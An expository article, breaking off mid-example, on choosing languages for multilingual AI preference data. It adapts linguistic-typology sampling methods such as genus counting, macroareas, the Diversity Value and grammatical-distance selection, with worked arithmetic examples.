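# Balanced sampling of languages and cultures for preference data

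## Preference data, language families and the problem of related languages

Preference data record which of several answers to a prompt a person preferred, though sometimes a second language model stands in for the person. Developers use them to train and test language models. Nobody can pay annotators in all 8,000 or so languages, so anyone who wants preference data in more than one language has to choose which to include. Linguistic typologists, who compare languages across the world, have dealt with a similar choice since the 1970s. They design their sampling methods to keep closely related and neighbouring languages from dominating the sample.

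### How a comparison trains a model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One candidate response is a wish for the user to draw strength from their faith. Another is a secular reminder that healing takes time. An annotator picks one, and the dataset gains a row with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

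With thousands of such rows a developer can fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of two gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if most annotators chose the religious answer, similar answers score higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for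 drifting too far from the starting model.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT with about 40 contractors and mostly English prompts. They acknowledged that the result matched the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly their labelers and themselves, rather than human values in general.

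A developer can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a score computed from the language model's own probabilities can replace $r(x,y)$. This score is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where the log ratio measures how much more probable an answer is under the model in training than under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the two models close. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, most strongly when the score ranks the pair in the wrong order.

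On either route, the prompts determine which situations the training covers, and the annotators decide what counts as a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic researchers have found that judgements from models work about as well. Lambert also says it is unsettled how many people it takes to represent a population.

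### Families, genera and neighbours

WALS, the World Atlas of Language Structures, classifies languages mainly at two levels, family and genus. A family is the largest group that specialists widely accept as descending from one ancestor. Indo-European, for example, includes English, Russian, Persian and Hindi. A genus is a group within a family whose languages are fairly obviously related, even without detailed comparative work, and which is no more than about 3,500 to 4,000 years old. Germanic, which includes English, German and Dutch, is a genus, as are Slavic and Celtic. Basque has no known relatives, so it counts as a family and a genus as well as a language.

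The linguist Matthew Dryer, who introduced the genus level, calls the atlas's assignments of languages to genera educated guesses. Creoles fall outside the ordinary classification, so Haitian Creole has no place in the tree despite its millions of speakers.

Languages also grow alike through contact, when their speakers trade, intermarry and use each other's speech. Romanian, Bulgarian and Albanian belong to three different genera, yet all three attach the word for "the" to the end of the noun, a feature that spread around the Balkans. Such contact is normal. *Large and ancient linguistic areas* (Bickel 2015) cites a figure that half of all languages have a neighbour within 30 kilometres.

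To limit the effect of contact between languages, typologists divide the world into macroareas, continent-sized regions chosen so that languages in different regions are unlikely to have influenced each other much. *Some principles on the use of macro-areas in typological comparison* proposes six: Africa, Eurasia, Australia, North America, South America and Papunesia, which covers New Guinea and the islands around it. According to Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, each area must contain at least 250 languages, its parts should lie close together, and the borders between areas should be short.

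### Why French, Italian and Portuguese are not three tests

Suppose a developer suspects that reward models rank answers badly in languages with grammatical gender, and finds that a model does badly in French, Italian and Portuguese. The three results are not independent evidence, because all three languages inherited gender from Latin, along with a script and a large shared vocabulary, any of which might be the real cause.

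If a language is equally likely to have or lack a trait, three unrelated languages will all have it one time in eight, but three languages that inherited its presence or absence from a common ancestor will all have it one time in two.

The example is close to practice. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, which are all Indo-European.

Typologists encountered this problem in studies of word order. *Statistical bias control in typology* (Guzmán Naranjo and Becker, 2022) cites Dryer's complaint about an earlier survey that included 33 Bantu languages. Those languages were not independent cases, so the survey could estimate how common each word order is but could not establish that human languages favour one. About 40% of subject-verb-object languages belong to one family, Niger-Congo. Dryer reckoned that if historical events had not made that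 family so large, subject-verb-object order would be little more than half as common as subject-object-verb order.

Dryer (2000), in *Counting genera vs. counting languages*, measured how often chance alone can make one language type look preferred when languages are counted individually. Genera vary widely in size. Bantoid has 646 languages and Oceanic 493, while a third of all genera have just one. Dryer wrote a program that randomly gave every genus one of two types, with even odds, and then counted the languages of each type. In 15% of 1,000 runs, the split was more lopsided than 60 to 40 because a few big genera had been given the same type.

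### What a sample can stand for

The terms "universe", "frame" and "sample" come from a 1978 paper by Alan Bell, the first devoted to language sampling according to *Phenomenon-based language sampling* (Miestamo, 2025). The universe is everything the claim is about, typically all human languages. The frame is the part of the universe a researcher can access, and the sample is what the researcher draws from the frame.

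*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to the testing of language models, where the sampling frame includes only languages with suitable datasets. The frame should be smaller still for preference data, which requires annotators for hire and a model that can write readable candidate responses. *CAPO* (2025) describes translation as the usual way of making multilingual preference data. Machine translation extends the data to more languages but adds no new people's judgements, because each translated record keeps the choice made between the original answers.

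How to draw the sample depends on the question.

A simple random sample suits questions about frequency, such as how many languages have a given trait. The sample has to be large, and big families will make up much of it. Researchers can reduce the big families' share by stratifying, which means dividing the sampling frame into families or regions and sampling languages from each.

In linguistic typology, a probability sample consists of languages that are as independent of each other as possible. It is suited to testing whether a tendency holds for languages in general, after accounting for inheritance and contact. A sample with more languages than there are families in the sampling frame must include related languages, so probability samples tend to be limited to about 100 languages.

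A variety sample aims to include as many kinds of language as possible, even rare ones, to show what features languages can have. Until the late 1970s, linguists widely believed that no language put the object first, but researchers then reported such languages, mainly from the Amazon. Testers of language models can similarly use a variety sample to find where a model fails.

A convenience sample consists of whichever languages are readily available. Strictly, it supports claims only about those languages. Natural language processing (NLP) papers seldom state which kind of sample they use, and *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) concludes that their sampling in effect resembles convenience sampling.

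Choosing languages for convenience can distort results substantially. In the 2024 preprint of their framework, Ploeger and colleagues tested how well multilingual BERT sorted Bible verses by topic. Its average accuracy was 39.7% on the 20 languages that appear most often in papers claiming typological diversity, but 13.7% on all 1,506 available languages. A sample of 20 languages spread out by grammatical distance also gave 13.7%, and 20 languages drawn at random gave 14.3%. Nearly all of the overestimate therefore came from using convenient languages, and very little from not spreading the sample by grammatical distance. Multilingual BERT is a small, old model, so the size of the gap may be different for current chatbots.

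Some typologists now doubt that careful sampling is worthwhile, because statistical models can correct for kinship and contact between languages afterwards. Miestamo grants that this has made probability samples "more or less obsolete". But Miestamo and Sinnemäki (2025), in *Sampling matters*, answer that a sample has to represent the variation that exists as well as control bias. They give the example of a sample with 190 Austronesian languages and 10 Tupian ones from South America, which no statistical correction could make representative of the world's languages. The same limit applies to preference data, since a developer can reweight the comparisons already collected but cannot use reweighting to supply comparisons for a language that was never sampled.

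### Three ways a sample goes wrong

Linguists call the trouble with the 33 Bantu languages genealogical bias: too many members of one family.

Areal bias is the same problem with regions instead of language families. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker describe a comparison of seven typological samples that gave different rates for how often verbs carry a marker agreeing with the subject. The sample with the highest rate also had the largest share of North American languages, and the sample with the lowest rate had the smallest.

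Bibliographic bias is the overrepresentation of languages that scholars have described well. Croft (2020), in *Diversity/dispersion of descriptive/typological knowledge by language*, traces the notion to Bell. Grammars of more than 300 pages exist for only about 23% of languages. *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS* found that the 200-language sample of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) has too many Eurasian languages and too few South American and Papuan ones.

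Just as linguists tend to sample languages that have detailed published grammars, AI developers tend to collect data in languages that have plenty of internet text and volunteer annotators. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alignment dataset from more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, with English, German and Spanish making up 80% of the data.

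### Measuring a model and training one

Typologists built these methods to find things out, and they transfer most easily to testing, where the aim is to estimate how a model behaves in untested languages. They might have improved the choice of languages in a recent paper, *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026). The paper checked a model judge against human opinion by having native speakers compare answers in eight "typologically diverse" languages: Arabic, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. Arabic and Hebrew belong to one genus, three of the others are Indo-European, and all eight originated in Eurasia. The budget had already ruled out another fifteen languages. Replacing Hebrew with a language such as Swahili would have provided more information with the same number of annotators, if Swahili was among the languages available for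 selection.

Choosing training data is a different problem, because training a model in one language changes its behaviour in others. *CroCo* (2026) reports consistent gains in most languages from a reward model built on a multilingual base model and trained only on English preferences. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in each of eleven languages separately and found that much of the improvement carried over to other languages. English was often not the best source. For two Qwen models, training in Bengali improved Chinese the most, although the two languages are unrelated, while Swahili transferred much less.

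So the best languages to train on need not form a representative sample, and a model trained on a balanced set could even score lower on average than one trained on a lopsided set. These results do not show whether a reward model trained on English choices ranks answers as Bengali speakers would when the right answer depends on local custom. If it does not, that is a reason to collect comparisons widely, independent of transfer.

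It seems nobody has yet used typological sampling to choose the languages for a preference dataset. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) comes close. It uses translated preference pairs in languages chosen for a mix of resource levels and for "typological and script diversity", within the limits of the available test sets. These criteria don't amount to a procedure that another team could repeat to get a comparable list. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, use an algorithm to identify the most informative languages during training. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, balance communities across seven countries without reference to language families.

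The clearest precedent comes from outside preference data. *MASSIVE* (2022), a 51-language dataset for training software to understand requests, first narrowed the candidate languages by cost and the availability of workers. It then used the genera (groups of related languages) in the World Atlas of Language Structures to make the selection more diverse.

Typological sampling of preference data is a proposal, and it assumes that people's preferences follow language families, which needs testing. Related languages inherit much of their grammar from a common ancestor, so they provide little independent evidence about grammar. A model may well behave similarly in French and Italian because the two share so much vocabulary and spelling. It is far less certain that the people who judge the answers also agree more when their languages are related. Annotators in Brazil and Portugal share a language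 but may want different things from a chatbot. Hindi and Tamil belong to separate families, but their speakers in India may have similar preferences because they live under the same laws and watch many of the same films.

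## Sampling languages by family and region

Nobody yet knows whether people's preferences vary by language family, and a developer who wants to find out needs a sample that no family or region dominates. Typologists use several procedures to draw such samples. At sample sizes practical for preference data, the choice of procedure greatly affects which languages are included.

### Counting genera area by area

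The simplest procedure is one that Dryer published in 1989 to test whether human languages prefer one grammatical type to another. For many traits the languages of a genus are typically all alike, so Dryer counts genera instead of languages, in four steps:

1. Sort the languages into genera.
2. Count each genus once for every type it contains. The spoken Semitic languages of today put the verb either between subject and object or at the end, so Semitic adds one to each of those counts.
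3. Keep a separate count for each continent-sized area.
4. Accept that languages prefer a type only if it leads in every area.

Dryer illustrates the last two steps with the order of possessor and possession in subject-verb-object languages. Some put the possessor first, as in "the farmer's house", and others second, as in "the house of the farmer". The numbers are counts of genera.

| Order | Africa | Eurasia | Southeast Asia and Oceania | Australia and New Guinea | North America | South America | Total |
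|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor first | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| Possessor second | 26 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 45 |

"Possessor second" has many more genera overall, but it leads in only four of the six areas, and more than half of its genera are African. Outside Africa, the other order is slightly ahead, 21 to 19. Dryer concluded that the overall lead was not evidence of a preference. Counting genera had removed the effect of a few huge genera, but not the effect of a trait that is common across a whole continent.

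The rule is strict. If neither type had an advantage and each area were a coin toss, one type or the other would lead in all six areas only one time in 32. But a real preference with an 80% chance of showing up in each area would show up in all six only 26% of the time. Passing the test is therefore good evidence for a preference, while failing it is weak evidence against one. Each area also counts equally, however few genera it contains, and North America's result in the table rests on three.

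The same test would work for a claim about language models, such as the claim that reward models rank answers less accurately in languages with elaborate verb endings. The developer would need languages with and without such endings in every area. A test set with no Australian or North American languages can't meet that condition, however large it is.

### How much two genera can do

Subject-verb-object order is less common when counted by genus than by language. About 42% of languages have it, but only about 26% of genera. Dryer traced the difference mainly to Bantoid and Oceanic, the two largest genera. In Dryer's database, 14 of 15 Bantoid languages and 23 of 37 Oceanic ones have this order. Applying these proportions to the 646 Bantoid and 493 Oceanic languages gives about 909 languages with this order, or 14% of the world's total. Subtracting these 14 percentage points from 42% leaves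 28%, close to the figure for genera.

The subtraction slightly overstates the effect of Bantoid and Oceanic, because it removes their subject-verb-object languages from the count but leaves all 1,139 of their languages in the total. When all 1,139 are excluded, about 34% of the remaining languages have subject-verb-object order. The two genera then explain roughly half of the gap, which is still a lot for two groups out of several hundred.

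### Maslova's objection

In 2000 the linguist Elena Maslova challenged the practice of counting genera. A genus descends from a language spoken some 3,700 years ago, so a count of genera resembles a census of the languages of that time. Her mathematical model, in which languages split and die out at constant rates, implied that these births and deaths would hardly have changed the share of each language type since then. The ancient census would therefore be no better a guide than a modern one. If the world had fewer than 1,000 languages at that time, as she thought likely, the ancient census would be a worse guide because it is a smaller sample.

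Dryer answered by programming the model. One version started with 600 languages, each with a 9.7% chance of splitting and a 3.5% chance of dying in any century. In 96% of 1,000 runs, a type that began with half of the languages ended with between 45% and 55% of them, much as Maslova had said.

But the sizes of the model's genera did not match those of real ones. The largest genus in all 1,000 runs had 172 languages, while Bantoid has 646. Only 5% of the model's genera had a single language, compared with a third of real genera. Dryer argued that no model with constant rates could produce both so many tiny genera and a few giant ones. When people move into a region, their language may split many times while the languages already there die out, and elsewhere a language may go 2,000 years without splitting.

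This reply included Dryer's simulation with real genus sizes. A further version accounted for families by giving each later genus in a family an 80% chance of matching the first. The share of runs more lopsided than 60 to 40 rose from 15% to 31%. In 7% of runs, one type was more than twice as common as the other, although the two had equal numbers of genera. Dryer assumed the 80% rather than measuring it, so the 31% is better evidence that similarity within families increases the imbalance than of how much it does. The increase is credible because eleven of the thirteen genera with 100 or more languages belong to three families: Austronesian, Niger-Congo and Sino-Tibetan.

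Dryer also denied that counting genera amounts to counting ancient languages. Proto-Semitic probably put the verb first, but the count includes Semitic under the two word orders that its spoken languages have now. Dryer thought there could easily have been as many languages 3,700 years ago as there are today, since hunter-gatherer languages typically have fewer than 10,000 speakers each and a small world population could have supported thousands of them.

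Dryer made the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether big genera can distort a count. Maslova also made a broader proposal, to study how likely languages are to change from one type to another instead of how many have each type today, and Dryer called that view fundamentally right. The mathematician Fritz Schweiger, in a commentary printed alongside Dryer's, regretted that Maslova had not tested the approach on a single example.

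A remaining weakness of the genus as a unit is that another linguist might draw the boundaries differently. Archaeology gives some support for treating Bantoid and Oceanic as genera, because it dates the spread of both groups to well within the last 4,000 years. But the age limit is only a maximum, and Germanic and Slavic are both considerably younger than 3,500 years, according to WALS. Pairs of languages from different genera may therefore have been separate for very different lengths of time.

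### Where one area ends and the next begins

Sampling by region matters because a regional pattern can be mistaken for a universal one. In most of Eurasia, languages that put the object before the verb also put the adjective before the noun. Outside Eurasia, such languages more often put the adjective after the noun, as Comrie, Dryer and colleagues point out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures. Linguists once took the Eurasian pattern to be the normal one because their samples had too many Eurasian languages. Mainland Eurasia has fewer than 20% of the world's languages, and the island of New Guinea alone has more.

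The borders between areas are partly a matter of choice, and Dryer changed them. His 1989 version had five areas, including one for all of mainland Eurasia and a Pacific one covering New Guinea and Australia. By 1992 he had added a sixth, for Southeast Asia and Oceania, which included all Sino-Tibetan and Austronesian languages. With five areas, one type leads in all of them by chance one time in 16, and the sixth area makes this less likely. The result for the possessor example is the same under both maps because South America breaks the pattern in each.

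The borders of Dryer's six areas partly follow language families. *Some principles on the use of macro-areas in typological comparison* criticises the areas in the World Atlas and divides the world by landmass instead, arguing that this makes the areas more geographically independent of each other. A developer's dataset in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Vietnamese would cover two of Dryer's areas but only one landmass, Eurasia.

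No map of this kind guarantees that its areas are independent. Bickel discusses proposals for ancient contact areas larger than any continent, including one around the rim of the Pacific. If that area is real, languages in New Guinea and the Americas share some of their history, and six areas provide fewer than six independent tests. The typological database Autotyp has a finer map of 24 areas, drawn with the help of archaeology, anthropology and genetics, but a preference dataset with 20 languages could not include one from each.

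### The Diversity Value

Dryer's method is for testing claims and doesn't specify how many languages to take from each family. In 1993, Jan Rijkhoff, Dik Bakker and colleagues addressed that question for variety samples with the Diversity Value, which is computed from the shape of a family tree. It gives more places to families with more branches, especially branches near the top of the tree.

Brigada Villa (2025), in *MakeItSample*, describes a free program that carries out the method. Level 0 of the tree is the family itself, level 1 its main branches, and so on down to single languages. If $N_i$ is the number of branches or languages at level $i$, that level's contribution is

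$$C_i = C_{i-1} + (N_i - N_{i-1}) \times \frac{L-(i-1)}{L},$$

with $C_0 = 0$ and $N_0 = 1$. $L$ is the number of levels in the deepest tree under comparison. The bracket $(N_i - N_{i-1})$ counts the new branches at a level, and the fraction shrinks going down the tree, so that early splits weigh more than recent ones. The Diversity Value is the average of the contributions over the tree's own depth $D$:

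$$DV = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} C_i.$$

Brigada Villa works through an invented family of five languages with two main branches, group 1 and group 2. Group 1 splits directly into two languages, while group 2 splits into two smaller groups, one with two languages and the other with one. The deepest tree in the example has three levels, so $L = 3$.

- Level 1 has two branches, one more than level 0, at full weight. $C_1 = 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$.
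- Level 2 has four members (two languages and two small groups), two more than level 1, at a weight of two-thirds. $C_2 = 1 + 2 \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{7}{3}$.
- Level 3 has three languages, but the two that stopped at level 2 each get a placeholder, so that the count doesn't fall. That makes five, one more than before, at a weight of one-third. $C_3 = \frac{7}{3} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{8}{3}$.

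The three contributions add up to 6, and the average is 2. A second invented family has two branches and three languages, and the formula gives it $\frac{4}{3}$. (The paper's appendix prints $\frac{7}{6}$ because of an arithmetic error.) An isolate has no branches, so it would score 0 and be excluded from the sample. To avoid this, the method arbitrarily assigns it 1.

The value depends heavily on how finely linguists have classified a family. With $L = 3$, a family of eight languages that descend from their ancestor through three rounds of two-way splits scores about 2.3. If the same eight languages are listed directly under the ancestor, with no subgroups, the family scores 7. A flat tree may mean that the family broke up all at once, or that nobody has yet worked out the subgroups. In the second case, the method gives the family extra places because of a gap in the research.

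### From values to a list of languages

Brigada Villa's program assigns places in the sample from the top of the language tree down. If there are more places than families, each family gets one, and a random draw distributes the rest, with each family's chance proportional to its Diversity Value. If there are fewer places than families, the same draw decides which families are included. The program then repeats this process among the branches of each family until it reaches individual languages, which it picks at random.

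If the two invented families share four places, each gets one. The first family then has a chance of 2 in $2 + \frac{4}{3}$, or 60%, of getting each of the two remaining places. If the first family ends up with three places, its two branches get one each, and group 2 has a 56% chance of getting the third because its value is 1.25, against 1 for group 1. Saving the random seed lets another team draw exactly the same sample.

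Miestamo notes that typologists can very seldom carry out the last step, choosing at random within a group, because so many languages lack an adequate description. For preference data the obstacle would be a lack of annotators, and a developer would have to decide when to remove the languages that have none. It is better to compute the values on the full tree and then choose among the available languages. Suppose annotators are available for only the two languages of group 1 in the first family, but for all three languages in the second. If the developer removes the missing languages before computing the values, the first family's score falls to 0.25 and the second's to 1.25, and the first family's chance in the lottery drops from 60% to 17%. A family short of annotators would then look less diverse, and the bibliographic bias that the method already leaves uncorrected would also enter its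 weights.

The program controls only for family. Nothing in it prevents a draw in which most of the languages come from one region.

### The same method with two family trees

Linguists disagree about which language families exist, most of all in New Guinea. WALS divides the languages there into many more, smaller families than Ethnologue, an older catalogue of languages, does, because most specialists now doubt parts of the classification that Ethnologue followed. Glottolog also tends to keep families separate.

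That disagreement directly affects the sample. The table shows how many places the Diversity Value method gives each region under Ethnologue's 2005 classification and under Glottolog's 2015 classification.

| Region | 50 languages, Ethnologue | 50 languages, Glottolog | 200 languages, Ethnologue | 200 languages, Glottolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 | 7 | 35 | 31 |
| Eurasia | 8 | 6 | 19 | 16 |
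| Southeast Asia and Oceania | 4 | 4 | 44 | 5 |
| Australia and New Guinea | 10 | 13 | 33 | 77 |
| North America | 11 | 8 | 29 | 33 |
| South America | 13 | 12 | 38 | 37 |
| Isolates and unclassified | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In a sample of 200 languages, switching to Glottolog cuts Southeast Asia and Oceania from 44 places to 5, even though the languages are the same. Glottolog has more than 200 families, so each one, including Austronesian, gets at most one place.

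The columns for 50 languages are closer to what a preference dataset might attempt, but their allocation looks strange for that purpose. With either catalogue, about 20 or more of the 50 places go to indigenous languages of the Americas, while Indo-European, the family whose languages nearly half of humanity speaks, gets one. This is sensible for finding rare grammar, but a developer who wants to learn what chatbot users prefer would be unlikely to accept it without giving some weight to the number of speakers, which is a budgeting decision.

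Larger samples have the opposite problem. In the Ethnologue version, Niger-Congo and Austronesian together have 2 languages in a sample of 100, 52 in a sample of 200 and 270 in a sample of 900. Most of the added languages have relatives already in the sample. This matters less for variety samples than for probability samples, as Miestamo and Sinnemäki note, so variety samples can be much larger. Revere Perkins, in another commentary printed with Dryer's, thought the worry about independence was overdone because independence is a matter of degree.

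### Genera within macroareas

The Genus-Macroarea method is the main alternative for variety samples. It ignores most of the family tree and, in its basic form, takes one language from each genus it samples. Each macroarea's share of the sample is proportional to the number of genera there. Dryer's test gives all areas equal weight because a linguistic preference has to hold in each of them, but a variety sample has reason to include more languages from New Guinea than from Europe because New Guinea has more linguistic variety.

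With proportional shares, the least accessible area limits the size of the whole sample. For example, one macroarea might have 80 genera and another 40, with annotators available in 20 genera of the first but only 4 of the second. The second area can supply only a tenth of its genera, so a balanced sample can include only a tenth of the first area's genera, or 8 languages. A developer can accept this smaller sample of 12 languages, or use all 24 available languages and report that the second area is underrepresented.

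The method needs less information than the Diversity Value. Linguists often agree that some languages form a genus even when they disagree about how that genus is related to others, so most of the sample stays the same when families are split or merged. The method also gives no extra weight to a family for having a flat tree. However, a genus with one language counts as much as all of Oceanic, and the basic form of the method does not account for variety within such a large genus.

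A developer who already has data could apply the method to it. Miestamo describes sampling after collection, in which a researcher gathers data from many languages unsystematically and then draws a balanced subset from them. This leaves some of the data unused, but it would let a team test a reward model on a balanced part of an existing multilingual dataset without paying for new comparisons.

### A check on the World Atlas

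Even typologists who know these principles well do not always follow them. The World Atlas editors asked contributors to cover a core sample of 100 languages if possible, and encouraged them to add another 100. Comrie and colleagues state where they departed from balance. They included seven Oceanic languages in the sample of 200 because the Pacific would otherwise have been nearly empty on the maps, and five Bantu languages for a similar reason. They also felt they should include major languages of Eurasia even when two were closely related, such as English and German, French and Spanish, and Modern Hebrew and Egyptian Arabic. Among related languages, they mostly chose the one with the best grammar book.

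In *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS*, Harald Hammarström compared the atlas's coverage with "what could have been done", using a database of the families that had adequate descriptions at the time. A lack of grammars therefore could not explain the imbalances he found. The 200-language sample over-represented Eurasian languages at the expense of South American and Papuan ones, and the imbalance was highly significant. The atlas's largest map, which covered the order of object and verb in 1,370 languages, over-represented North American languages instead, while South American and Papuan languages were still under-represented.

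The editors suggest that anyone reusing the sample keep only one language per genus, which would remove 26 languages. At most four of these are from mainland Eurasia, and they include two Papuan languages (Kobon and Usan) and two South American ones (Carib and Urubu-Kaapor). Removing close relatives in this way would therefore do little to correct the regional imbalance that Hammarström found. Correcting it would require adding languages from South America and New Guinea.

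Developers will probably be tempted to make exceptions, as the atlas's editors were. Leaving out German because the sample already includes English seems unreasonable when German annotators are easy to hire and German customers are waiting. The editors at least published their exceptions, so others could measure the effect.

### Languages without relatives, and languages without a tree

Bickel counts 44% of the families in Glottolog as isolates, and 47% in Autotyp. A sample that picked families at random and took one language from each would therefore be nearly half isolates. Some catalogues avoid this by listing isolates together as if they formed one family, but the same sampling method would then leave most of them out.

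Sampling by family also skips creoles and pidgins, which don't fit in the family tree, and sign languages, which WALS treats as too little studied to classify. Nigerian Pidgin alone has tens of millions of speakers. Typologists can accept these gaps when they study inheritance, but in preference data the gaps would accidentally exclude a large group of users. A developer could treat creoles and pidgins as a separate group and sample from it across regions.

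Using one language to represent a family can also give a misleading picture of that family. Bickel asks what linguists would think of Indo-European if Hindi were its only surviving language. They would suppose that the family favoured grammatical gender and a split system of marking subjects. If only English survived, they would suppose the opposite. A developer who includes only one Indo-European language faces the same uncertainty, and the annotators for that language would have to represent all Indo-European speakers from Lisbon to Dhaka.

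A sample with one language per genus also cannot show whether speakers of closely related languages agree more in their preferences, because it contains no close relatives to compare. Answering that question requires a deliberately unbalanced sample. Typologists who study language contact have recently sampled languages in sets of three: a language, an unrelated neighbour, and a relative that is in contact with neither. Hungarian, Slovak and Finnish would make such a set. If Hungarian annotators agreed with Slovak annotators more often than with Finnish ones, region would predict preferences better than family, at least in that part of Europe.

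## Selecting languages by measured grammatical distance

Sampling by family assumes that unrelated languages differ. Linguists have recorded the grammar of more than 2,000 languages in a common format, so a computer can measure the difference between two languages without using a family tree. Ploeger and colleagues based their sampling framework, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, on such measurements.

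### What "typologically diverse" has meant

An earlier survey by four of the same researchers, *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, examined how NLP papers choose languages. They searched titles and abstracts and found 110 papers that claimed a typologically diverse selection. The median paper used 11 languages, and four papers did not name theirs. English appeared in 63 papers and German in 60, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten.

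Many papers gave no reason for calling their languages diverse. Some counted language families and others listed grammatical traits, but most of these did so only after choosing the languages.

*A Call for Consistency in Reporting Typological Diversity* (Poelman, Ploeger and colleagues, 2024) used a toolkit called lang2vec to average the syntactic distance between all pairs of languages in each of 103 papers. On lang2vec's scale, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The papers' averages ranged from 0.42, for one whose "3 typologically diverse languages" were English, French and Spanish, to 0.86, for one that used North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh.

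A lopsided selection of languages can raise a model's average score. XTREME-R, a popular multilingual benchmark, has many strongly suffixing languages and no strongly prefixing ones. On its task of matching sentences with their translations, the average score of the model XLM-R drops by 12 points when each type of inflection counts equally instead of each language. But two of those types have only one language each, and those two languages account for most of the drop.

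### How well family stands in for grammar

Ploeger and colleagues object that family membership is binary. Dutch, German and Hindi are all Indo-European, but Dutch is far more like German than like Hindi. Picking languages at random within each family can also give a different sample each time.

For 32.42% of the languages in Grambank, a database of grammatical traits, the language with the most similar grammar belonged to another family. In most of the 25 largest families, pairs of languages had the same answer to fewer than 60% of the database's questions on average.

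The 60% figure is doubtful, because languages drawn at random match on 66% of questions elsewhere in the same paper, and related languages are unlikely to be less similar than random ones. Missing data probably explain the contradiction. The paper's formula counts a question with a missing answer as a mismatch, and the family comparison seems to have included poorly described languages that the later experiments left out. The same problem may inflate the 32.42%, because a poorly described related language can score as less similar than a well-described unrelated one. Isolates also inflate it, since their nearest neighbour has to come from another family.

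Even if the figure is right, about two-thirds of languages have their nearest neighbour within their own family, in a database with more than 200 families. Family is therefore a fairly good but imprecise guide to grammar. The Danish distances suggest that it is weakest for distant relatives. Spanish, which is in the same family as Danish, is 0.37 farther from it than Norwegian is, while unrelated Japanese is only 0.10 farther than Spanish.

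### Why typologists avoid selecting on grammar

Typologists have a good reason to sample by language family rather than by grammatical features. If a linguist wants to know how common verb-final order is and picks languages that differ in word order, the result will reflect the selection. Ploeger and colleagues argue that this circularity doesn't arise in testing language models, because the outcome is a model's score rather than a grammatical trait.

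A developer can pick languages by grammar and then record which answers people prefer without circularity, because the selection does not depend on those preferences. Researchers routinely select cases that differ in a suspected cause, but selecting them by outcome causes problems. A sample of unusual grammars still does not represent the world's languages, so its average score may differ from theirs.

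### Turning a grammar into a distance

Grambank covers 2,467 language varieties and 195 questions. Of these questions, 189 are yes-or-no, such as whether a language has articles. The other six concern word order, such as whether a numeral comes before or after its noun, and a language can allow both. The framework splits each of these six into two yes-or-no questions, so that every language becomes a row of ones, zeros and missing values.

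Grambank's designers tried to avoid questions whose answers follow logically from each other, because a single trait would then count twice. Traits that merely tend to occur together can still cause this double counting.

The distance between languages $l$ and $l'$ is

$$\text{dist}(l,l') = \sqrt{\frac{d}{|s|}\sum_{f \in s}\left(V(l)_f - V(l')_f\right)^2},$$

where $V(l)_f$ is language $l$'s answer to question $f$, $d$ is the number of questions, and $s$ is the set of questions that have an answer for both languages. Each disagreement adds one to the sum, and the fraction scales the sum up to make good the gaps. (The paper gives $d$ as 209, although 189 plus 12 is 201. The choice of languages is unaffected, because $d$ stretches all distances equally.)

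If 150 of 200 questions have answers for both languages, and the languages disagree on 60 of those, the distance is $\sqrt{\frac{200}{150} \times 60} = \sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9. Two languages with answers to all 200 questions would be equally far apart if they disagreed on 80. The formula assumes that languages disagree as often on the unanswered questions as on the answered ones.

To limit distortion from gaps, the researchers drop any language missing more than 25% of its answers. Two languages at that limit might still have only half the questions answered for both, so each disagreement between them would count double. This matters because the method is meant to find outliers, and a coding error can make a language look like one.

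### MaxSum and MaxMin

Finding the most diverse set of 20 languages would mean comparing an astronomical number of sets, and the researchers' attempt at an exhaustive search never finished. They use two shortcuts instead, which differ only in the third step:

1. Take the language with the largest total distance from all others in the sampling frame.
2. Add the language furthest from it.
3. Under MaxSum, add the language with the largest sum of distances to those already chosen. Under MaxMin, look up each remaining language's distance to its nearest chosen language, and add the one for which that distance is largest.
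4. Repeat step 3 until the sample is full.

A toy example with four languages and 20 questions shows how the two can part ways.

| Pair | Disagreements | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 | 4.00 |
| A and C | 15 | 3.87 |
| A and D | 8 | 2.83 |
| B and C | 5 | 2.24 |
| B and D | 8 | 2.83 |
| C and D | 7 | 2.65 |

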